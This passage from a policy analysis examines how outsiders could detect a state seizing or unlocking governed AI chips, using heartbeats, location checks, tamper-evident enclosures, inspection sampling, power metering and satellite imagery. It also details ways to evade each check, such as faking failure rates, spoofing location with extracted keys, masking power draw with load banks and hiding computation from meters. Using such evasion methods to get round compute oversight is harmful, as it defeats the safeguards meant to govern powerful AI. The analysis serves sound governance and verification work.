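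This answer would often be true. Meta's figures correspond to about 9 failures per 100 chips each year, although engineers may have repaired some of the chips and others may have failed more than once. Suppose the keyholders of 100,000 chips know only that between 7% and 9% should fail permanently each year. If the true rate is 7%, the state can report that 9% failed and take 2,000 working chips without exceeding the expected range. Random variation matters much less than this uncertainty about the rate, since it would usually change the yearly total by fewer than 100 chips. The keyholders would know least about the failure rate of a new chip model, which has no record of failures.

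Those monitoring the chips could ask to see the broken ones, and a state that had none to show would need another explanation. But until someone examined the broken chips, the heartbeat data would fit the state's claim of breakage as well as it would fit seizure or unlocking.

Chip smuggling today gives some idea of how long a disappearance can remain in dispute. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, which would be 25,000 chips at $40,000 each. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that some shipments contain only a handful of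 chips and others 10,000. The chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, where somebody relabels them, and the shell company then disappears.

By September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as indisputable that people were diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knew how many. That December, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

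Most of these chips sent no regular check-in signal, and Nvidia had a commercial reason not to investigate too closely. A licensing system would have shown sooner that chips were missing. It might not have settled the dispute over where they were, particularly if a government was helping to hide them.

### Licences signed under duress

Licences signed under threat are still valid, so outsiders need some other sign of coercion, such as a duress signal, a hidden message that something is wrong. Some burglar alarms, for instance, accept a second code that appears to switch off the alarm but also calls for help.

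Keyholders could hide a similar message in a licence. The signature method in Petrie's main design uses a new random number for each signature, and the signer can choose that number to carry a message that only a partner with a shared secret can read. The partner would need to see the licences, and the keyholder's staff would need to control the random number. The secure modules that Petrie recommends for storing keys normally generate this number themselves. Once the government had taken over the key, its own employees could sign licences and leave the message out.

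Recipients may also ignore the signal. In March 1942, German forces in the occupied Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), and made him keep transmitting to London. Lauwers left out the security check meant to show that an agent was free. SOE ignored the omission and sent about 50 more agents into German hands over the following year or so. Keyholders could make the same mistake, especially if honest colleagues sometimes forgot their own security checks.

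A warrant canary is a statement, published regularly by an organisation, that it has received no secret government orders. The organisation stops publishing the statement to signal that an order has arrived. This is meant to work because a law can forbid the organisation to reveal an order but may not be able to make it lie.

The record of canaries is mixed. In 2016 the discussion site Reddit dropped from its transparency report a statement that it had never received certain secret national security demands. When users asked about the omission, its chief executive said he had been advised to say nothing either way. Riseup, a Seattle collective that provides email accounts to activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016 and confirmed in February 2017 that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI. Users had noticed the lapse but waited about three months for an explanation, compared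 with the 14 days allowed for confirmation in the earlier example. They could not have learned from the missing statement that the warrants concerned two accounts linked to extortion.

A government willing to force keyholders to sign licences could also force them to renew a canary. Regular in-person meetings with foreign keyholders would make this harder, since officials would have to let the coerced keyholders travel or explain why they could not.

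Changing the quorum rule so that every licence needed at least one signature from outside the host state would be more reliable than either kind of signal. Coercing the keyholders at home would not be enough, so the state would have to coerce a foreign keyholder or break the locks, and either would give outsiders another chance to notice. But the foreign keyholders, or a government that controlled them, could then stop the chips.

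### Checking where a chip is

A heartbeat shows that something is replying, and a location check can help show where the reply comes from. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* advises against relying on satellite navigation for this. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

IAPS prefers to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its identity key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives five milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Using several landmarks can narrow the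 area.

A state can delay a reply to make a chip appear further away, but it cannot send a signal faster than light. The method is therefore best at proving that a chip is close to a particular place. In Grunewald's example, a fast reply to a landmark in Malaysia can rule out the chip having gone to a distant country.

IAPS estimates that these methods are accurate to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and other conditions. Some calculations use the usual speed of internet traffic, which congestion and indirect routes reduce. An attacker with dark fibre, a private optical cable free of other traffic, can send messages faster than that and make a chip seem closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre would avoid this error but leave a much larger area in which the chip could be.

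CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for Beijing, but not that it has moved to a military base across the same city. The method also cannot show who is using a chip. It would give no warning of covert unlocking or compelled licensing, because in both cases the chips stay in place.

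The check also relies on the chip's identity key staying secret. A state that extracted the key could copy it to a computer in the old data centre, which would answer the landmarks while the chip worked somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy.

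Changes over time may be more informative than any single measurement. IAPS suggests looking for chips that have stopped reporting their location and chips whose usual delay has suddenly changed. Either would be a reason to investigate but not proof of theft, since a new network route can also change the delay. A sudden change in delay could reveal a move within the host state if the new building had a noticeably different connection, even when measurements from the landmarks could not locate that building.

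CSET likewise expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but believes their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The obvious response for a host state that controls access to its own data centres would be to delay the inspectors, which would lengthen the confirmation lag.

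Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later cited an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the roughly $4 billion price of 100,000 H100s. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, who used to work on firmware at Intel, said the necessary update would probably not take Nvidia much work.

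### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it first offered to data centres as opt-in software. The tool uses communication delays and other data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips over the internet) outside the United States to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), and Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites.

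Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no indication of what would happen to a company that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can provide, which excludes older H100s. Three days after the announcement, Huang's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), acknowledged that no company could stop smuggling alone.

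The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, the location-verification bill of May 2025, by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, several sources expected the Senate to include the act in its annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress was still considering the act at the end of November.

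Nvidia's industry association opposed the tracking rules as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

One provision in the committee's version would suit a warning system well. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a requirement to inform the Commerce Department whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. A chip's failure to answer would therefore have to be reported even without evidence of theft, as would signs of tampering. But the rule would allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first. If the department set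 that at 30 days, the report could arrive after the state in the earlier example had already unlocked its chips.

Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticises the bill's deadlines and inspections. The department would have a year to require basic security mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and stronger ones might not become compulsory for about four years. The bill lets the department choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks but does not say that they must be random, so an operator who knew the date of an inspection could bring missing chips back for it.

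The bill would not create a licensing system. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation.

Location checks would also reveal little about a seizure inside the United States. The bill covers chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, and Nvidia's new requirement covers cloud companies in other countries, so neither would apply to chips in a domestic data centre that an American president seized. Reports under the bill would go to the Commerce Department, whose officials work for the president, and Nvidia designed its tool to support audits by the same department.

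## Tamper evidence, cameras and inspectors inside the data centre

The host state may be able to fake the messages that heartbeats and location checks rely on, but physical evidence from inside the data centre can be harder to fake. A seal can show that somebody has opened a chip's casing, a camera can show technicians removing racks, and an inspector can take a chip away and examine it. These measures work best against covert unlocking and diversion. They would not reveal compelled licensing, because nobody touches the chips. How soon they produce a warning depends largely on how often somebody checks the evidence.

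### How a secure enclosure works

A secure enclosure is a casing around a chip, a server or a whole rack that is hard to open and that registers attempts to open it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main methods. One is to embed a fine mesh of conducting wire in the walls and measure its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the external power is off.

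Engineers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small processors that store secret keys. AI chips are harder to enclose because each produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or coolant has to pass through the wall, and every opening gives an attacker a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

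A large enclosure is quicker to introduce than a small one, because engineers do not have to fit it as closely to a particular chip. But it contains more parts that can fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta's training runs to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 hours of chip operation. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month. If a technician opened the rack each time, broken seals would become routine. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, so that a sealed unit can keep working after a few failures.

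### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Tamper evidence is a lasting sign that somebody has opened or altered a device. Tamper response disables the device or erases its secrets when sensors detect an attack. Petrie and Aarne recommend tamper evidence against a state that wants to stay hidden and tamper response against one that acts openly. A government that has already sent soldiers into a data centre has little reason to worry about broken seals, but it would care if the chips destroyed themselves.

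Nobody learns that a seal has been broken until somebody inspects it or the device reports it. If a technician breaks a seal the day after a monthly inspection, it may go unnoticed for a month, which is as long as outsiders had in the earlier example of a seizure. An electronic sensor could report the break within seconds, but only if the host state lets the message out. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any chip that misses one. A missed signal, like a missed licence renewal, could be caused by an ordinary fault, so somebody would still have to visit.

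Tamper response helps mainly by lengthening *U*, the time needed to unlock the chips. A device could discharge a large capacitor to burn out its own circuits, or permanently change thousands of tiny connections so that the chip no longer works. The state would then lose a chip with each failed attack. This would not deter a government from practising, since 100 ruined chips at $40,000 each would cost $4 million. False alarms would also destroy chips. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered wrongly each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, and the operator would press for less sensitive sensors.

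Some enclosures combine both approaches. They use a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the casing. Damage to the casing changes the key, so the chip can no longer sign messages or decrypt data that it needs. This works without a battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. If every chip needed the same encrypted firmware, one leaked decrypted copy could undo the protection for all of them.

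Nobody has published a test of how long such defences would hold against a state. In April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. None had been publicly reported broken, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The summary of a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference also warns that tamper-evident enclosures have limits when an attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

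How much work it takes to defeat each additional enclosure matters more than whether a state can defeat one, and Petrie and Aarne say that this is difficult to estimate. At two hours per chip, the workshop in the earlier example needed 83 days. An enclosure that added eight hours per chip would increase that to 417 days, giving inspectors more than a year to discover the work.

### Power logs and cameras

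Technicians usually have to switch a chip off to alter it by hand. Aarne and Petrie propose that each chip keep a log of when it was on and off, and that its owner explain every gap to inspectors. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues estimate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 unexpected failures a day. A workshop that altered 1,200 chips a day would create 25 times as many gaps as those failures could explain.

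A state could use a planned shutdown to hide gaps in the chips' logs. If it closed a hall for a week to replace the cooling system, that work would be an innocent explanation for the gap in every log there. Inspectors could ask to watch the work, but they would have to arrive during that week. The log also needs a reliable clock and protected memory, or an attacker who tampers with the chip could rewrite the log too. Unless the chip sends its log out with each heartbeat, nobody will see the gaps before the next inspection.

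Cameras could give a faster warning. Aarne and Petrie want a trusted party to install tamper-resistant cameras, which could watch far more chips than visiting inspectors could, as long as the pictures do not reveal what the chips are computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a simple version in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and then set up cameras, mainly to check that no chips leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes adding infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors, and monitoring the gates and other points through which equipment passes.

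Observers would still have to interpret the camera images by matching each visit to a rack with a repair record. With 48 failures a day, technicians would have an innocent reason to open a rack about every half hour. A small team altering a few chips a day could therefore pass as a repair crew, though a team removing 1,200 a day could not.

Who receives the footage also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. If a president seized a domestic data centre, footage sent to foreign keyholders, a court or a legislative committee would be harder to suppress than footage sent only to a government department.

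### How many chips inspectors must check

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work at the start, when they check that the building and its hardware match what the state has declared. They would return when the operator replaced equipment, for random checks, and for challenge inspections, which another party can demand if it suspects a violation. The world already has millions of AI chips, so inspectors could not examine every chip often and would have to rely on samples.

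A close relative of the earlier sampling formula applies here. If inspectors choose *s* chips at random from a site with *N* chips, of which the state has altered *m*, their chance of choosing at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*s*

If inspectors choose 60 chips from 100,000, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 5,000 altered chips. If the state has altered only 50, the chance is 3%. The average number of visits needed to find an altered chip is 1 divided by the chance of finding one on each visit.

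MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) uses the same formula and states the condition that every check must find the flaw if there is one. The last column of the table shows what happens if a check recognises only one altered chip in ten.

| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Chance of discovery per visit | Average visits needed | Average visits if checks spot 1 in 10 |
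|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 1.05 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 2.2 | 17 |
| 50 | 3% | 34 | 334 |

Monthly inspections would take nearly three years on average to discover 50 altered chips, or about 28 years if the checks were poor.

Even a 95% chance of discovery may not give timely warning. The workshop with 100 workbenches could alter 5,000 chips in just over four days. If inspectors come once a month on a day the state cannot predict, the state will finish the work before they arrive about six times out of seven. They would probably find the altered chips, but the state could already have been using them for weeks.

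Inspectors would do much better against an attempt to alter the whole site by hand. The number of altered chips would grow by 1,200 a day, so inspectors would find some on almost any visit after the first few days. With monthly visits, they would discover the work after about 16 days on average, when more than two months of it remained. This assumes that the checks are reliable and that the work leaves a physical sign, which a software attack might not.

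Larger samples would help, but they soon become impractical. Finding at least one of 50 altered chips 95% of the time would require about 6,000 checks per visit. If each check took an hour, a team of four could do 60 checks in two working days but would need about nine months for 6,000. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips the state has altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. Cankaya and colleagues use a version of this calculation for data records, in which 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of revealing that an operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, however many there are.

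Checking more chips means checking each one less thoroughly. MIRI expects that inspectors could superficially examine most of the units in a data centre. Opening a server reveals more but takes it out of service. X-rays can show differences from the official design. Taking a component apart in a laboratory may reveal a well-hidden change but destroys the component. Inspectors might therefore look briefly at hundreds of seals on each visit and take away only a few chips.

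### Asking to see the broken chips

Inspectors could also help detect missing chips. In the earlier example, a state had taken 2,000 of the 9,000 chips it reported as broken. If inspectors picked 14 of the 9,000 at random and asked to see them, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would be missing.

For this to work, the state must keep every broken chip until somebody has checked it, or send it to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise it could claim that missing chips had already been recycled. Inspectors would also need to recognise each chip, so that the state could not show them a substitute. One low-tech method, mentioned by Harack and colleagues, is to mark chips with adhesive glitter and photograph the pattern, which would be hard to copy.

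Yearly checks of this kind would confirm a theft long after it happened, so monthly checks would be more useful. If the state spread the thefts evenly over the year, it would report about 750 failures a month, of which 167 would be false. A sample of 14 reported failures would again have a 97% chance of including at least one false one.

### What was ready by 2026

Like Scher and Thiergart, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators say its highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

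Proposals for international agreements still rely heavily on human inspectors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. States may accept foreign inspectors more readily in a data centre than at a missile base, because walking past the racks reveals little about what the chips are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would nevertheless allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites.

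Secure enclosures for AI chips are less mature. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024), published on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes of guaranteeable chips by the end of 2025. In an undated job advertisement posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, the company TamperSec sought engineers to design and prototype its enclosures for AI hardware. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial that would begin with two servers of eight H100s each. An independent team would attack the system and publish the results even if the defences failed. A trial on sixteen chips would show little about reliability across a large data centre, but it could give outsiders better evidence about how long an attack takes.

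Widespread use would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work, or between 2030 and 2034 if work began in December 2026. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years.

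### When the host state ends access

Loss of access is one of the fastest and clearest signs that something is wrong. If a host state stopped inspections by expelling the inspectors and cutting the camera feeds, outsiders would know about the cameras within minutes and about the inspectors within a day. A faulty chip could explain a missed heartbeat, but no routine fault would explain the expulsion of inspectors.

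Expelling inspectors does not show what the government intends. It might be about to unlock the chips, or it might be protecting a military secret or retaliating in an unrelated dispute. Outsiders could no longer examine seals, count chips or see whether technicians were removing racks, and they would not know whether they had 30 days left or only three. Without these checks, which are the most likely to settle the question, confirmation could take longer than the 14 days allowed in the earlier example.

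Keyholders could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance to treat a loss of access as a violation. They could, for example, promise to stop issuing licences after 24 hours without cameras or inspectors. In the example with 30 days left, detection would be almost immediate, confirmation would take one day and publication another seven. That would leave 22 days for a response instead of 6. The drawback is that a fire, a cut cable or a diplomatic quarrel could shut down a data centre, and keyholders would come under pressure to make exceptions.

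Under a related rule in the draft treaty, chips must be switched off if the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used, and inspectors or other approved checks must confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility and not disputes over sovereignty, also regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But if soldiers have taken over the building, they control that point, and nobody can verify that the chips are off without getting in. Withholding licences, by contrast, requires no access to the building.

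Much of the case for inspections assumes a "covert adversary", MIRI's term for a state that accepts monitoring and cheats only where it sees little risk of being caught. Such a state fails if it is caught even once, but the threat of discovery does little to deter a state that has already decided to seize the chips openly.

A state that still wanted to hide its intentions would probably reduce access gradually. It could postpone a visit because of a safety problem, take cameras down for repair or refuse an inspector's visa. Each excuse might be believable, but a three-week delay would let the workshop alter another 25,000 chips. An agreement could limit the total time lost each quarter, whatever the reasons, and treat exceeding that limit the same way as expelling the inspectors.

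Removing inspectors might also attract less attention in a domestic seizure. Expelling foreign inspectors would make the news, as it did when North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors, though a president could present it as a defence of national sovereignty. If the inspectors worked for the president's own government, a superior could assign them to another site, and the public might not find out unless one of them spoke out.

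## Power draw and satellite images

Power meters and satellites can still provide evidence after a government expels inspectors, because a data centre is a very large building that uses a great deal of electricity. This evidence is more useful if outsiders already know where the chips are. It is fairly easy to watch a known data centre for changes, but much harder to search a whole country for chips that the state has moved. Many proposals list the same tools for both tasks.

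### How much power a halted site draws

Chips without a valid licence cannot do useful work, so they should draw little power. If keyholders have stopped issuing licences and the data centre still runs at full load, somebody has probably unlocked the chips.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured idle and full-load power at a US national laboratory. Each H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test. Each CPU, a general-purpose processor that works alongside the AI chips, drew 64 watts when idle and 339 watts at full load. The laboratory has one CPU for every two H100s. At that ratio, 100,000 H100s and their CPUs would draw about 10.5 megawatts (MW) when idle and 86.5 MW at full load. Cooling, storage and networking would add to both figures.

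Idle chips do not all draw the same amount of power, however. According to *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), an H100 draws 71.8 watts with nothing loaded and 121.7 watts with a program loaded but no work to do. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, found the same pattern in six types of chip at a university. In one test, the power draw had still not fallen after about 34 minutes. They suspect that the chips stay at high clock speeds to resume work quickly. A governed chip whose licence expired mid-job might therefore settle at the higher level.

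| State of 100,000 H100s and 50,000 CPUs | Power | Share of full load |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, nothing loaded | 10.5 MW | 12% |
| Idle, program loaded | 15.4 MW | 18% |
| Full load | 86.5 MW | 100% |

Ordinary servers save less power than AI servers when they go idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports that two servers without AI chips drew 54% and 66% of their maximum power when idle. A site with many such servers would have a higher idle load than the table suggests.

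The 4.9 MW difference between the two idle levels could let a state hide unlocked chips that are running. It could tell outsiders that all its halted chips still had programs loaded, but clear the programs from most of them. The power saved would run about 6,500 unlocked chips and their CPUs at full load without raising the total power draw. Keyholders could prevent this by requiring the operator to switch chips off when their licences lapse, or by metering each server separately.

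### When the load would rise

Engineers need only a few chips to look for a flaw in the lock, and the site's load rises only when unlocked chips start work. If the engineers find a flaw that unlocks every chip at once, the load could jump from about 10 MW to 87 MW on the day the delay window closes. Outsiders would then have strong evidence of the attempt, but only after it had succeeded.

Unlocking chips by hand could give more notice. The workshop in the earlier example alters 1,200 chips a day. If the state started using each chip as soon as it was altered, the load would grow by about 0.9 MW a day and exceed the 4.9 MW of uncertainty in less than six days, with 11 weeks of work still to do. But the state could leave the unlocked chips idle until it had finished, losing only their early use.

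A state could also keep the load from falling. Engineers test new data centres with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate the demand of working computers. The state could switch on 76 MW of heaters as the licences expired and turn them down as the unlocked chips came into use, so the site's total power and heat would stay the same. This would cost about $7 million a month at the average US electricity price that Lei and colleagues use. The state would have to explain why a halted data centre was using so much electricity. It might claim to be testing the cooling system, but keyholders could reasonably demand to see the test.

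In compelled licensing, the chips have valid licences and everybody expects them to draw full power, so the meter would give no warning.

### How much work a meter can miss

The evidence is also weaker if the site has permission to do some work, as it would during covert unlocking, because the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers. An operator can declare work that appears to need a lot of energy, do it in a way that uses less, and use the remaining energy for something else.

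They calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that a trusted meter could miss, as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran only declared work:

β = the smaller of *h*(*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ)/*r*꜀ + *b* and γ(1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses at most *r*ₕ and at least *r*ₗ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least *r*꜀. *b* covers uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work can run because it uses a simpler number format. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by the machine time left over.

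For declared work on 16-bit numbers and hidden work on 8-bit numbers, the A100 measurements give an energy limit of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and a time limit of 2(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of the machine that the declared work uses. The most work can be hidden when *h* is 42%. At that point β is 1.16, so the meter readings cannot rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the machine could do if it ran only declared work. This worst case may not be achievable, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to hide work from the meter reached a β of at least 0.41. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, they could reduce β to 0.059.

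A halted site has no declared work that could mask hidden calculations, so *h* is zero and β falls to 0.26. This still overstates the danger because it assumes that the hidden calculations use only zeros. Realistic data can take nearly twice as much energy, which would reduce β to perhaps 0.14. Keyholders who want to use power draw as evidence therefore have a reason to halt a suspect site completely instead of only reducing its work.

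### The rhythm of training

A faster meter can show what type of work the chips are doing as well as how much. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, usually about once a second. Power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange. Inference has no regular pattern like this, because users' requests arrive at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated power readings for a whole data centre, the program found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate, when the operator made no attempt to hide them.

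One false alarm in 100 five-minute periods would still mean about three a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day and set a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. They tried eight ways of disguising the training. The best one varied the amount of work between exchanges and hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

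This could expose covert unlocking at sites allowed to run only inference, such as those in the early stages of Plan A. It would not help if the state wanted the chips for inference, such as running thousands of copies of a stolen model. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off false alarms. Nobody has yet tried the program on readings from a real data centre of this size.

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity companies commonly bill from hourly or quarter-hourly figures, which would show whether a site was halted but not whether it was training.

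### Who can read the meters

A site's operator, the electricity company and the grid operator normally have figures for its power use, and the host state can order all of them to keep quiet. Even without an order, large cloud companies rarely disclose how much power their sites use because they regard it as commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments could share electricity figures more readily than other intelligence, but a government breaking the treaty would have no reason to share them.

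Inspectors could instead clamp their own meter to the supply cable and send its readings abroad. Kimpson and colleagues note that existing sites could add such meters without giving outsiders access to the chips. The host state could still cut the connection. Outsiders would notice the loss at once, as with a camera feed, but would no longer know whether the load was rising.

Neighbouring countries might notice a very large change through a shared grid. In 2024, a power-line fault in Virginia triggered automatic switches that protect data-centre equipment, and 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid within 82 seconds. Distant grid operators can detect a loss of that size because it disturbs the frequency of the whole network. The 76 MW change in the example is about a twentieth as large and would probably be lost among ordinary fluctuations. A sudden drop can also have causes unrelated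 to licences, as it did in Virginia.

A state can power the chips without involving electricity companies by generating electricity on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power even 100,000 H100s covertly. Inspectors would need to meter every power source, including backup generators. Gas turbines would be easier to spot from above than a reactor inside a building, because their exhaust stacks and air filters are outside.

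If an American president seized a data centre, the local electricity company might provide useful evidence. In Memphis, the city's utility published satellite pictures marking two substations that serve xAI's Colossus data centre, and later announced that the site was receiving 150 MW. A city-owned utility does not answer to the president as a federal agency does. It could report that the site's power draw had fallen and then returned, but it would need the keyholders to confirm that the chips had no licences.

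### What pictures show at a known site

Ordinary satellite photographs can show an overt seizure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says high-resolution images, with pixels less than a metre across, can show entrances, security fences, roads and vehicles. Analysts could therefore spot a cordon, army trucks or a temporary building that had appeared since the previous image. The imagery company Vantor (2026) advertises software that compares repeated images of a data centre and automatically marks new activity and changes in access.

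Power draw and satellite images would help confirm a seizure that people on the ground had already reported, but they would not reveal its purpose. Satellite images cannot show a firmware change. FAS finds them more useful for following construction than for watching a finished site, where parked vehicles may be the only visible activity.

Thermal images can show whether a site's cooling is running. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a halted site should be much cooler than one at full load. The monitoring company SynMax demonstrated this with a drone survey of a 50 MW data hall with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the hall was not yet running.

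Thermal satellite images have usually been too coarse for this. Landsat 8's thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 metres, so a large building may cover only a few pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promotes images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which can show heat from separate parts of a site, such as chillers and substations. SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it can take pictures by day and night using mid-wave infrared. Infrared light does not pass through thick cloud, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Radar satellites can work through cloud and could show trucks or new buildings, but not heat.

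Cloud cover matters because a satellite may not return for several days. Planet Labs, an American company, photographs most of the world's land about once a day with pixels roughly 3 metres across. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free 10-metre images about every five days, and Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over most places every eight days. The last column of the table assumes the sky is clear on 40% of passes and that cloud cover on one pass is independent of cloud cover on the others.

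| Satellites | Type of image | Resolution | Time between passes | Average wait for a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Labs' daily service | Optical | 3 m | 1 day | 2 days |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | 10 days |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Thermal | 100 m | 8 days | 16 days |

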